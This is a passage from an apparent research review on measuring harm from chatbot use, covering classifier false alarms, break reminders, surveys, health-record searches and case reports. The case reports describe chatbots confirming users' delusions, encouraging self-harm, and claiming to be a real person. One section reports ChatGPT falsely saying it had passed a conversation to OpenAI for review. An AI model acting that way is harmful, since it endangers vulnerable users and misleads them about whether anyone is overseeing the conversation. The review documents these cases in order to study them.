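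Long conversations produce more false alarms if a single suspicious message flags the whole conversation. If the software misreads 1% of harmless messages, it will wrongly flag about 5% of harmless five-message conversations but 63% of harmless hundred-message ones. Phang and colleagues note this bias, and in their study of ChatGPT's logs they had the software judge each conversation as a whole, which should reduce it.

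Whether 11% is good enough depends on what the company does next. A suggestion to take a break wastes only a few seconds for the nine in ten flagged users who don't need it. A message to a teenager's parents about suicide can do serious damage if the teenager was writing an essay on *Hamlet*, so a company would want a person to check first. But the invented test would flag almost nine million of 800 million users. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who could not keep up with the disturbing messages they already had.

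### Checking flags against life outside the chat

Companies have mostly tested whether their software classifies conversations as a person would. Phang and colleagues checked each classifier on a small set of internal examples. Anthropic used conversations that people had agreed to share, and found that human reviewers also struggled to classify some of them. A classifier could match human reviewers perfectly and still be poor at detecting harm, because chat logs rarely record what happened to the user. The trigger tool described earlier avoids this problem because it relies on hospital charts, which record what happened to the patient.

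To test whether a usage pattern indicates harm, researchers would need to compare it with something measured outside the chat, such as a loneliness questionnaire, sleep recorded by a watch, or school marks. They would ask random samples of users with and without the pattern for consent, then measure the outcome without knowing which group each person was in. Repeating the measurement months later would show whether the pattern predicts a decline or is only more common among people who were already doing badly.

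Assessing the unflagged users costs the most because so few of them are dependent. In the example, only 300 of 988,815 are, so researchers would have to assess about 33,000 to find ten. They could save money by sampling mostly people who were almost flagged and weighting the results accordingly, if most of the missed cases are in that group. Unwell people may also be less willing to take part, which would make the test look better or worse than it is.

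The trial with MIT offers a partial check because it recorded people's use of ChatGPT and also measured their social contact, though only by questionnaire. Phang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.217 between time spent using ChatGPT and change in social contact, so time spent accounts for about 5% of the variation in that change between people. If both measures followed bell curves, about 18% of the heaviest-using tenth would be among the tenth whose social contact fell most, compared with 10% by chance. A company that flagged its heaviest users would therefore do better than chance but still be wrong about most of them.

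The amount and purpose of use together may indicate harm better than the amount alone. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that people who used chatbots for companionship had lower well-being, and that the link was stronger among those who used them more intensively. Nobody has shown how well this combination identifies individuals who are being harmed.

### Distress that comes first

A proxy signal cannot show whether heavy use or loneliness came first. In the MIT trial, participants with less social contact at the start went on to use ChatGPT more, though the correlation was only −0.09.

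Whether a chatbot contributes to a user's problem matters less when a company wants to offer help than when it wants to count the harm it has done or reduce it by limiting use. A widower who talks to ChatGPT all night because he can't sleep may welcome the number of a bereavement group whether or not ChatGPT is part of his problem. But if the chatbot isn't keeping him awake, locking him out at midnight takes away the conversation without helping him sleep. Finding out whether chatbot use causes such problems would take a randomised trial.

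### Harms that leave no pattern

Phang and colleagues point out that harm from repeated use may not occur within a single conversation, or be visible in people's exchanges with the model at all. Following each person over months helps, but it requires the company to keep a record of who seems lonely or suicidal. Many people would object to that record more than to the chatbot. The record would also have gaps, since each company sees only the use of its own product.

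Other harms would not be apparent even from a complete record of usage. The man who lost part of his pension through a chatbot's mistake about divorce law asked one question, got a clear answer and left. People whose opinions shifted while a biased assistant completed their sentences were doing a writing task. A pupil who copies her algebra homework from the chatbot and a classmate who has it explain each step both use it for twenty minutes on weekday afternoons. Software might distinguish the two pupils by analysing their messages, but finding the pension mistake requires checking the advice, and finding the shift in opinion requires knowing what people thought beforehand.

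Usage patterns are most useful for detecting dependence, lost sleep and acute crises, because these tend to change how people use a chatbot. A company that tracked only these patterns could report steady improvement while its chatbot's legal advice got worse.

### Break reminders and parental alerts

The most common response to long sessions is a reminder to take a break. OpenAI had added these reminders to ChatGPT by October 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) announced more frequent reminders for teenagers and described tools that let parents block use at set hours and receive alerts about possible self-harm. The following month, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced the addition of alerts about eating disorders.

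OpenAI published its first figures on teenagers' use of ChatGPT in October 2026. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours without stopping. In nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared, the teenager paused or ended the chat within five minutes. OpenAI presented this as a sign that its measures were working.

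The figure means little without knowing how many would have stopped anyway. Suppose that conversations long enough to trigger a reminder normally last another eight minutes on average and end at a steady rate. The share that would end within five minutes without any reminder is then

1 − e^(−5/8) ≈ 46%

which is also nearly half. The true average might be much longer, in which case the reminders do have an effect, but the published figure cannot settle it. OpenAI could find out by withholding the reminder from a random half of long conversations. It would also need to count use over the whole day, because a teenager who stops at ten o'clock may be back by a quarter past. No such test seems to have been published, let alone one that measured sleep or loneliness.

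Parental alerts did poorly in an outside test. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no alert arrived. According to Geo News, OpenAI replied that linking can take hours and that much of the testing may have finished before the alerts were active. The testers answered that some accounts had been linked long enough, and that alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations.

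Tests with more than a dozen staged accounts cannot show how often alerts fail for real teenagers. But if the system does wait for weeks of evidence, it could avoid false alarms, such as alerting parents to a teenager's essay on *Hamlet*, but it would alert them too late when a teenager is in immediate danger.

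## Surveys over time, cohorts and health records

A provider's logs cover only what happens in conversations, and the trials of chatbots and loneliness lasted about a month at most. To find out how users fare over a year, researchers have mostly surveyed them or searched records kept for other purposes. The researchers did not assign people to use chatbots, so the links they found between use and problems have several possible explanations.

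### One survey of 20,847 people

*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 20,847 people in the spring of 2025. About one in ten used AI every day. Of these daily users, 32% had at least moderate symptoms of depression on a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, compared with 26% of the other participants. After adjustment for differences such as age, income and education, people who used AI once a day scored about one point higher than people who never used it.

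Depression may instead make people slightly more likely to talk to a chatbot, which would be reverse causation. Of the participants with at least moderate symptoms, 12.5% used AI daily, compared with 9.6% of the rest. A third factor could also affect both, which would be confounding. For example, someone who can't sleep may become depressed and also spend half the night asking ChatGPT questions. Perlis and colleagues say their results fit AI use causing depression, depression causing AI use, or neither.

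Personal use was linked with depression, while use for work or school was not. This could be because personal conversations do harm, or because depressed people have more personal problems to discuss. In *Beyond Frequency*, a study of Chinese university students, how often students used AI overall was not linked with depressive symptoms. Students who used AI to search for information had slightly fewer symptoms, and those who used it for chat or companionship had slightly more.

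### Four surveys in a year

Researchers can learn more about whether loneliness or chatbot use came first by surveying the same people repeatedly. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia for a year. They surveyed participants every four months about how often they had used chatbots socially, for example for companionship or advice on life decisions, and how emotionally isolated they had felt (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). In any one survey, 26% to 30% reported some social use.

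In outline, this kind of analysis makes two predictions from the same answers:

isolation now = part due to isolation four months ago + part due to chatbot use four months ago

chatbot use now = part due to chatbot use four months ago + part due to isolation four months ago

The first term on each line matters most. Suppose two women are equally isolated in January, but only one of them talks to a chatbot. If she is more isolated than the other woman in May, her isolation in January can't explain the difference.

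Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and that people whose use had increased tended to feel more isolated four months after that. When the researchers replaced the single question about isolation with a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use no longer significantly predicted a loss of connection.

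In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn argues that social connection is a more stable part of how people see themselves, so a chatbot is less likely to shift it within a year. This explanation is plausible, but the result could also plausibly be due to chance, because the researchers tried two measures and found the effect on only one. They describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution.

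They also asked about major events such as a move or a breakup, because these could make a person both lonelier and more inclined to use a chatbot. A breakup tended to lower people's sense of connection four months later, but it was not followed by more chatbot use. This counts against one obvious confounder, though a survey can't cover every event that might affect both loneliness and chatbot use.

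The time between surveys affects what they can detect. *The Dynamic and Reciprocal Relationship Between Problematic Internet Use and Loneliness* surveyed 753 Finnish adults six times. When a person's internet use was more problematic than usual, that person was also lonelier than usual, but problematic use did not predict loneliness six or twelve months later, nor did loneliness predict problematic use. If heavy use makes people lonely within days and the feeling then fades, surveys six months apart will miss the effect.

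A chatbot can also appear both helpful and harmful in the same data. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed students three times. Feeling supported by a chatbot predicted less loneliness in the next survey, but it also predicted more anxiety about dealing with people, which in turn predicted more loneliness. The researchers tried a stricter analysis that compares each student with their own usual level instead of with other students, but the calculation produced no result.

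### Character.AI users a year later

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Americans who already used the companion app Character.AI. About a year later, they reached 439 of them again, of whom 108 had stopped using chatbots. The researchers measured how intensively people used chatbots, how much they used them for companionship and how much they confided in them. They calculated well-being as the average of answers to six questions on topics such as life satisfaction and loneliness.

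Their first model is a chain. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to do so a year later, and people who did so a year later had lower well-being than their first survey would have predicted. The researchers express each link in standard deviations and multiply the two:

0.42 × (−0.08) ≈ −0.03

Someone whose use was one SD above average at the start would therefore be only 0.03 SD lower in well-being a year later by this route, a tiny difference. Apart from this chain, use at the start had no significant link with later well-being.

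The second model adds the time people spent with others in person. Heavier users at follow-up spent less time with other people (−0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher well-being (0.14). Multiplying these gives the part of the link between chatbot use and well-being that runs through in-person contact, about −0.02. According to the abstract, lower in-person contact "mainly explained" the link, but the unexplained part is larger, at −0.06. That remainder was not statistically significant, which does not show that it is zero. Among the 331 people who were still using chatbots, it was −0.11 and significant. Time with other people accounts for less than a third of the link in either group.

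A more serious weakness is that the follow-up survey measured chatbot use, time with others and well-being at the same time. As in the MIT trial, adjusting for people's answers at the start can't correct for later events, such as losing a job. Zhang and colleagues tested their result by simulating how much people had used chatbots between the two surveys. The link stayed negative, but it weakened as they gave more weight to use at the start. That could mean that the effects of chatbots fade, or that unhappiness late in the year led people to use chatbots more at that time.

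The study could also understate harm. Half of the original participants had used Character.AI for more than a year before the first survey. If using it had already made some of them unhappier, their starting scores would reflect that harm, and the analysis would measure only later changes.

People who used the chatbots intensively at the start used them more for companionship a year later, even after the researchers adjusted for initial companionship use. Among the 331 who continued, the number who described a companionship-like relationship rose from 173 to 217. Users might not notice such a change because it can happen without their deciding to look for an artificial friend. For example, someone might download an app to play a detective story and slowly come to rely on the detective for company.

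### Who came back

Zhang and colleagues lost 63% of their sample, mostly because people had left Prolific, the website used to recruit them. Heavy users were less likely to return, and people with low well-being were more likely to.

The raw averages are misleading because the people who returned for the second survey were less happy to begin with. Satisfaction with life averaged 4.99 out of 7 among all 1,182 people in the first survey and 4.41 among the 439 who returned. Some of that drop comes from the change in who answered.

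Drop-out can also create a link or hide one. Suppose that a study starts with 400 heavy users and 600 light users, and that half of each group become unhappier during the year, so heavy use makes no difference. If half of the light users return whatever their mood, 50% of those who answer will be unhappier. The result for heavy users depends on which of them return:

| Heavy users who return | Number returning | Share unhappier |
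|---|---|---|
| Half of all | 200 | 50% |
| Half of the unhappier, a quarter of the others | 150 | 67% |
| A quarter of the unhappier, half of the others | 150 | 33% |

In the second row, the chatbot seems harmful, perhaps because contented users were too busy to answer the survey. In the third row, it seems helpful, perhaps because the worst-off users had stopped answering messages from anyone.

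Zhang and colleagues used a standard correction, which estimates from the first survey how likely each person was to return and adjusts the results accordingly. It works well if people dropped out for reasons that the first survey measured. As the researchers acknowledge, it can't do much about a user who never opened the invitation because their mood collapsed in the eighth month. Dropout was less severe in Folk and Dunn's study, where 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys.

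People who return may still answer inaccurately. Someone who fills in a questionnaire on a bad day may exaggerate both their loneliness and their reliance on a chatbot, which creates a link between two answers in the same survey. This is a greater risk for Zhang's follow-up than for Folk and Dunn, who linked answers from surveys four months apart. Forgetfulness usually has the opposite effect, because random errors in people's estimates of their chatbot use make a real link look weaker. Some people may also hide their use out of embarrassment.

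### What clinicians write down

Hospital records avoid some of these problems because patients don't have to fill in a questionnaire or suspect the chatbot. A Danish team searched the psychiatric records of nearly 54,000 patients in one region, covering September 2022 to June 2025. They searched more than ten million notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 alternative spellings that ChatGPT had suggested, and found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read each note independently and settled disagreements by discussion.

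The researchers judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of the patients. The most common problems were delusions (11 cases), suicidal thoughts or self-harm (six) and eating disorders (five). Another 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as to understand their symptoms or relieve loneliness.

Nobody had systematically asked these patients about chatbots, so the search could find only cases where the subject came up and a clinician chose to record it. The notes mentioned chatbots for about one patient in 430. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites surveys, mostly of the general public or of chatbot users, in which roughly 25% to 50% of people had used chatbots for their mental health. Even if only a tenth of the Danish patients had used a chatbot for any purpose, the notes would mention it for only about one user in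 43. The search also missed notes that named only another product, such as Gemini.

Multiplying the 38 cases by 43 would be wrong, though, because a psychiatrist is much more likely to record that a chatbot confirmed a patient's delusion than that it helped the patient plan a meal. The 38 are a minimum for the number of cases in which chatbot use and worsening illness occurred together in a way that looked suspicious. They are not strictly a minimum for harm, since some of these patients might have become just as ill without a chatbot.

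Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who leads the research group, calls the cases "the tip of the iceberg" in Aarhus University's *New research*. He also thinks part of the rise in such notes reflects growing awareness among staff. A hospital that began asking every patient about chatbots would record a jump in cases even if no one had become more ill. Asking might still not be enough. *The Parallel Consultation* notes that some patients mention that they use a chatbot but not what they tell it.

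A search of American health records also found few cases. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) looked for AI-related words in the records of 215,712 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center and kept only those with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. In 28 patients, chatbot use appeared to have worsened the psychosis. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use, so a keyword match alone is not enough to identify a case.

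Of the 28 patients whose chatbot use seemed harmful, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 whose use seemed neutral. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people in the early phase of the illness may be especially vulnerable. But psychiatrists usually ask new patients far more about recent weeks than they ask patients they have treated for years, so they may be more likely to hear about a new patient's chatbot use. The researchers recommend routinely asking patients about AI use, which would help distinguish these explanations.

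### Browsing habits from before ChatGPT

Some records can show chatbot use without relying on patients to mention it or doctors to ask about it. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, used data from over 200,000 American households where software on home computers logged every website visited from 2021 to 2024. The researchers could therefore see what people did online before they first tried ChatGPT and what else they did online afterwards.

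A simple before-and-after comparison could still be confounded, so Blank and colleagues used an instrument, something that makes people more likely to take up a product but should not affect the outcome in any other way. Their instrument was how much of a household's browsing in 2021 went to websites whose functions ChatGPT could largely perform, such as Wikipedia and homework sites. These habits can't have been a response to ChatGPT because it did not exist then.

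Households that scored one standard deviation higher on this measure were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have tried ChatGPT by the end of 2024. As in the deactivation experiments, the researchers then scale up the result, here by dividing the difference in browsing between higher- and lower-scoring households by the difference in the share that took up ChatGPT.

The researchers estimate that adopting ChatGPT increased leisure browsing by about 150 log points, to roughly four and a half times what it would otherwise have been, while time on productive websites did not change. They infer that ChatGPT helped people finish online chores faster and gave them more free time.

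An effect that large deserves some suspicion. Dividing by 0.025 multiplies both the difference between households and any error in it by 40, so a difference of less than 4% in leisure browsing would be enough to produce the effect. For example, if a family's daughter spent 2021 on homework sites and left school in 2023, the family's computer would show less homework and more entertainment whether or not anyone used ChatGPT. Blank and colleagues adjusted for income, age, region and the general mix of browsing, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

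The data also do not show whether the extra leisure benefited anyone. Blank and colleagues treat it as a gain, which it probably is for a tired parent. But the software did not record phone use or offline activity, so an evening of videos that replaced football would look the same as one that replaced an hour of comparing insurance policies. To detect isolation, researchers would also need a record of time spent with other people.

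### Agreement with the trials

Folk and Dunn's result for isolation agrees with the French trial, in which daily conversations with AI made people lonelier, and the American trial, in which giving up AI made them less lonely. Zhang and colleagues' finding on in-person contact also fits the American trial. This agreement adds some support because the surveys and the trials have different weaknesses. However, counting the studies would overstate that support, since reverse causation or confounding could have produced the links in the surveys.

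Survey results are mixed. In *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, people in Guangzhou who used AI for company were less lonely than those who did not, especially if they had few human connections. Among the users, those who were more emotionally dependent on the AI were lonelier. The researchers surveyed each person only once, so they can't rule out that less lonely people were more willing to try something new. Still, the result fits Dunn's view that AI companions could be more valuable to isolated older people than to students.

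The surveys can also help show whether loneliness leads people to use chatbots, which the trials could not do because they assigned people to use them. Folk and Dunn's data suggest that loneliness does have this effect, which raises the possibility of the vicious circle mentioned in Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, an article about earlier work by Zhang and Zhao.

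How much a circle matters depends on how strong its links are. Suppose one extra SD of loneliness increases chatbot use by 0.1 SD, and one extra SD of use increases loneliness by 0.1 SD. One trip around the circle then adds 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01 SD, of loneliness, and later trips add almost nothing. If both links are 0.7 for a particular user, the first trip adds 0.49 SD, and the circle eventually almost doubles the original increase in loneliness. An average across 2,000 people could look like the first case even if a few dozen of them were in the second.

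## Case reports of users who could not recognise or report harm

Some people are too ill to answer a survey and are unlikely to complain. Most of what is known about them comes from accounts of individual cases by doctors, lawyers, relatives and journalists. In many of these cases, the user never reported anything, and someone else found the conversations on a phone or computer weeks or months later.

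### Delusions

People hold delusions with conviction, so someone whose chatbot agrees with a delusion will rarely see a fault in the product. Østergaard, who leads the Danish team that searched psychiatric records, suggested in 2023, before he had any cases, that chatbots might feed delusions in people prone to psychosis. Two years later he wrote that users, worried relatives and journalists had been sending him accounts that matched this.

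*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that coded messages online were guiding him on a mission. After six weeks on an antipsychotic, he had improved only a little. His parents told the doctors that he had become more secretive, and by then he was spending most evenings alone with an AI. If nobody had mentioned the AI, the doctors could easily have attributed the poor result to the drug alone.

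Relatives have also complained to the FTC. A mother in Utah said ChatGPT was advising her son, who was having a delusional breakdown, to stop taking his medication and telling him that his parents were dangerous. According to the agency's summary, which Gizmodo published, she had not contacted OpenAI because she could not find a phone number. The FTC does not verify such complaints, so hers is evidence of what she believed was happening and of her difficulty contacting the company.

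Some users recover and report the harm themselves. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) covers a suit by a man with bipolar disorder over his own manic episode. Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, spent three weeks in May 2025 convinced that he and ChatGPT had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics. He began to doubt it after consulting a rival chatbot, Google's Gemini, and then asked ChatGPT to report itself. ChatGPT replied that it was passing the conversation to OpenAI for review. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who studied the transcript, found that ChatGPT could not do this. Brooks also wrote to OpenAI directly, but a less persistent user would have stopped there, believing that he had reported the problem.

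A delusion can also harm someone who has never used the chatbot. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate sued four months later, alleging that ChatGPT had confirmed his belief that she was a threat to him, according to Edelson PC (2026), the law firm that brought the case. His estate sued separately, and in April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss that suit, rejecting OpenAI's argument that it overlapped with the first, as The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports. The judge did not decide whether ChatGPT had contributed to the deaths.

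### Suicidal crisis

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents found the conversations after his death and sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT made him psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him prepare. They also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them (Fortune, 2025).

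OpenAI denies responsibility in its court filing, which Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) summarises. OpenAI said Adam had told ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it, and that people around him had ignored his requests for help. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and accused OpenAI of finding fault with everyone else, including Adam. OpenAI also says in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family's complaint quoted the conversations selectively.

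If OpenAI's count is right, ChatGPT responded to signs of a crisis more than 100 times, yet no complaint reached the company. The transcript contained the warning signs, but the user's parents did not read it until it was too late to help him.

A California court has since joined *Raine v. OpenAI* with similar suits for pretrial work. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) quotes the plaintiffs' motion, which described eight of the suits. Five of those eight concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, so somebody else had to bring the case. The judge approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs in August 2026, according to *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (MLex, 2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that four more private suits followed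 in October, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers expect these to join the others. These steps are all procedural and don't settle whether ChatGPT contributed to Adam's death.

### Children

Children may not know that a complaint channel exists, and a child below an app's minimum age would have to admit being underage in order to complain. Yet in a national survey of almost 11,000 people aged 13 to 17, cited in *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026), a quarter had used chatbots for mental health support.

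Aquilina's own patient was a 13-year-old girl whose parents brought her to a London emergency department. She had not slept for a week, believed that others could hear her thoughts, and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents had confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages to a chatbot, going back three months. The chatbot had falsely told her that someone she liked felt the same way. When she asked about past lives, it suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a cold and a slight fever, and her doctors tested her extensively for a physical illness.

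The parents of another 13-year-old girl, in North Carolina, are suing Google. They allege that its Gemini chatbot, on her school-issued laptop, drew her into a "life-threatening obsession", according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*. The case is at an early stage.

### Cognitive impairment

Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old from New Jersey, had been cognitively impaired since a stroke and had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. In March 2025 he set out for New York to visit "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot he believed was a young woman. The chatbot had repeatedly told him it was a real person and had given him an address. He fell on the way and died three days later.

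His wife noticed the danger and tried to stop him, but she could not attribute it to a chatbot. She suspected that a human swindler was luring him to the city. The case became public five months later, when the family showed the messages to Reuters. Meta declined to comment to Reuters on the death.

### Dependence and the fear of losing the chatbot

Someone who relies on a chatbot has a good reason not to report harm, because a worried parent or doctor may well take the chatbot away. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old boy in Florida, began using the companion app Character.AI in April 2023. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that when his parents confiscated his phone, he sneaked it back or found other devices, and that he used his snack money to pay for his subscription. He died by suicide in February 2024. Garcia sued the company that October.

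Character.AI expressed sympathy and promised more protection for minors, and in late 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats. In court it argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, covered its chatbots' output. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway declined to accept this argument at that stage and let most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* proceed. She did not decide whether the app had caused the death, because a judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that the alleged facts are true. In January 2026, according to the website AI Productivity, Character.AI agreed to settle lawsuits over harm to teenagers, including Garcia's, so a jury will not hear the evidence in her case.

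### Shame

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, had a human therapist but told only ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts. After she died, her parents searched her journals for an explanation. Her best friend thought to check her ChatGPT history five months later. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, wrote in the *New York Times* that the chatbot had urged Sophie to seek help but had also made it easier for her to hide how bad things were. Reiley did not accuse the chatbot of killing Sophie. Sophie may have kept silent as much to spare other people as out of shame, and in either case she could not have complained about the chatbot without revealing what she was hiding.

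Embarrassment can also keep users from telling the people they live with what they are doing. A man CNN identified only as James told his wife he was building something like Amazon's Alexa, when he believed he was freeing a conscious being from inside ChatGPT. He recognised his own situation when he read a newspaper article about Allan Brooks.

### Harms that users post about

Other users describe harm in public without help. *My Replika Cheated on Me and She Liked It* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) studied 35,390 excerpts from conversations with Replika, which 10,149 people posted as screenshots on Reddit between 2017 and 2023. Two researchers classified 2,000 excerpts by hand, and GPT-4o classified the rest. About 29% contained harmful behaviour by the chatbot.

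| Kind of behaviour | Share of the harmful excerpts |
|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | 34.3% |
| Breaking the rules of a relationship, such as coldness, control or infidelity | 25.9% |
| False or misleading information | 18.7% |
| Verbal abuse and hate | 9.4% |
| Encouraging self-harm or drug abuse | 7.4% |
| Invading privacy | 4.1% |

The 29% is a share of the screenshots that people chose to post, and people have little reason to screenshot ordinary chats. Some users also provoked the behaviour, for instance by giving Replika an imaginary weapon to see what it would do.

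Most of these categories describe conduct that a user can notice and dislike. The researchers generally identified unwanted sexual advances by the user's objection, so they would not usually have counted similar messages to a lonely adult who welcomed them. In one example, a user told Replika that his daughter had been bullied, and it answered with a remark about Monday, which angered him enough that he posted the exchange. If a user's Replika listened sympathetically every night until he stopped calling his friends, no single screenshot would show the harm.

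Teenagers have also described slower harm. Namvarpour and colleagues analysed 318 Reddit posts about Character.AI by users who gave their age as 13 to 17. The posts described signs of addiction, including withdrawal, relapse and needing to use it more and more, along with lost sleep and worse schoolwork. Many who stopped did so after recognising the harm. The teenagers described these problems to other users, so a company that read only its own support messages could have missed every post.

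The people in both studies, like those in the Reddit communities described earlier, had already recognised a problem. Their posts can help a company learn what to look for in other users, but a count of posts would leave out the girl in Aquilina's report, who thought she had special powers.

### What a case can establish

One well-documented case is enough to show that a kind of harm is possible. Before Brooks's transcript became public, a company might have doubted that an adult could spend three weeks in a shared mathematical fantasy with its chatbot. A transcript also shows the order of events, which doctors cannot reliably reconstruct from a patient's recollection alone. For example, it shows whether the user or the chatbot first raised the idea of a secret mission, and whether the chatbot's replies changed as the conversation grew longer.

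Case reports cannot show how common the harm is. Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025) lists suicides, delusions, eating disorders and other harms linked to about 30 chatbots, and describes itself as "necessarily anecdotal". The search used terms such as "chatbot adverse events", which were unlikely to find people whom a chatbot had helped. The report also includes tests in which adults posed as vulnerable users. These tests show that a chatbot can give a dangerous answer, but they do not record harm to an actual user.

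Adding up published cases can also overestimate the number of patients. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a 2026 review, numbers its material as cases, but its case 21 is a letter by experts and its case 22 is a review of other studies.

Known cases are also a skewed sample. Nearly everyone described above had a parent, a spouse or a close friend who looked at a phone, called an agency or hired a lawyer. Someone who lives alone and has lost touch with friends may be at greater risk, but has nobody to do this. Lawsuits skew the sample further, because few lawyers would take a case in which the only harm was increased loneliness. Bernard and Hendrix note that the examples in the states' complaints against OpenAI are mainly of physical harm, or of harm that could lead to it.

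### Would it have happened anyway?

OpenAI's reply in the Raine case raises the main objection to all this evidence. People in severe distress use chatbots as everyone else does, so some of them will come to harm soon after a conversation even if the conversation made no difference. The numbers support this. About nine people in every 100,000 worldwide die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users had the same rate, about

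900,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 81,000

of them would die by suicide in a year without any influence from ChatGPT. A few dozen lawsuits are therefore compatible with a chatbot that does no harm on average, or even prevents some deaths. They are equally compatible with a serious effect. If ChatGPT raised the rate by 1%, that would be another 810 deaths a year, which nobody could pick out from the rest by looking at them one at a time.

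The objection is weaker when applied to a particular person than to numbers. Even if Adam Raine had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, that does not show that he would have died that April without it. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a user's vulnerability and a chatbot's traits, such as sycophancy, act together to produce delusions. The paper offers this as a provisional mechanism and does not test it, but if it is right, we would expect people harmed by a chatbot to have had an earlier illness.

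Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 vulnerable people would have a psychotic episode in a given year without a chatbot, and 130 would have one with it. The share of the episodes that would not otherwise have happened is

(130 − 100) / 130 ≈ 23%

Of the 130 patients, 100 would have fallen ill without the chatbot, and the chatbot would have caused the other 30 episodes. The company could argue that any given patient would probably have fallen ill anyway. Civil courts usually ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, so on these figures alone all 130 patients would lose their cases.

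Even if a person would have come to harm anyway, a chatbot may affect when the harm occurs and how bad it is. Shah and Morrin (2026) describe a man in his thirties whose mania they attribute to drugs, in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*. He might well have become manic without a chatbot. But in the excerpts they publish, the chatbot appeared to confirm his delusions and contradict medical advice, which could have made the episode longer or more dangerous.

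Transcripts are most useful when researchers can compare them with records of the person's health before they started using the chatbot. Both sides in the lawsuits already argue about the person's earlier health. OpenAI stresses Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts, while the North Carolina parents describe their daughter as "once-healthy".

Researchers could separate the chatbot's effect from lasting vulnerability by comparing each patient's chatbot use in the week before an episode with their use in ordinary weeks. A family history of psychosis is the same in both, so it cannot explain a difference. But people who are becoming manic sleep less and talk more, so heavier use could be the first symptom of the episode rather than a cause. Researchers would have to check the timestamps against independent signs of illness, such as lost sleep recorded by a smartwatch, to see which came first.

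The withdrawal of GPT-4o would provide a cleaner test, because its date did not depend on any user's health. If the model had been worsening delusions, hospital admissions for psychosis should have fallen among its heavy users over the following months. Researchers would need users' consent to link their usage records to their hospital records, and the most unwell users may be the least likely to give it.

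## How to build outcome tracking for chatbot use

Outcome tracking means measuring what happens to chatbot users over time, whether or not they complain. A company or health authority would need it to learn how users fare in general, since matching GPT-4o's heaviest users to their hospital records would answer only one question about one model.

Online platforms already have much of the infrastructure for tracking outcomes. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, but a typical experiment lasts between three days and three months and is meant to predict business results, such as how many people will still be active in six months. To find harm, a company would have to measure other outcomes and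 wait longer. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating a chatbot as "an intervention whose effects on humans can be measured" with the tools of the behavioural sciences.

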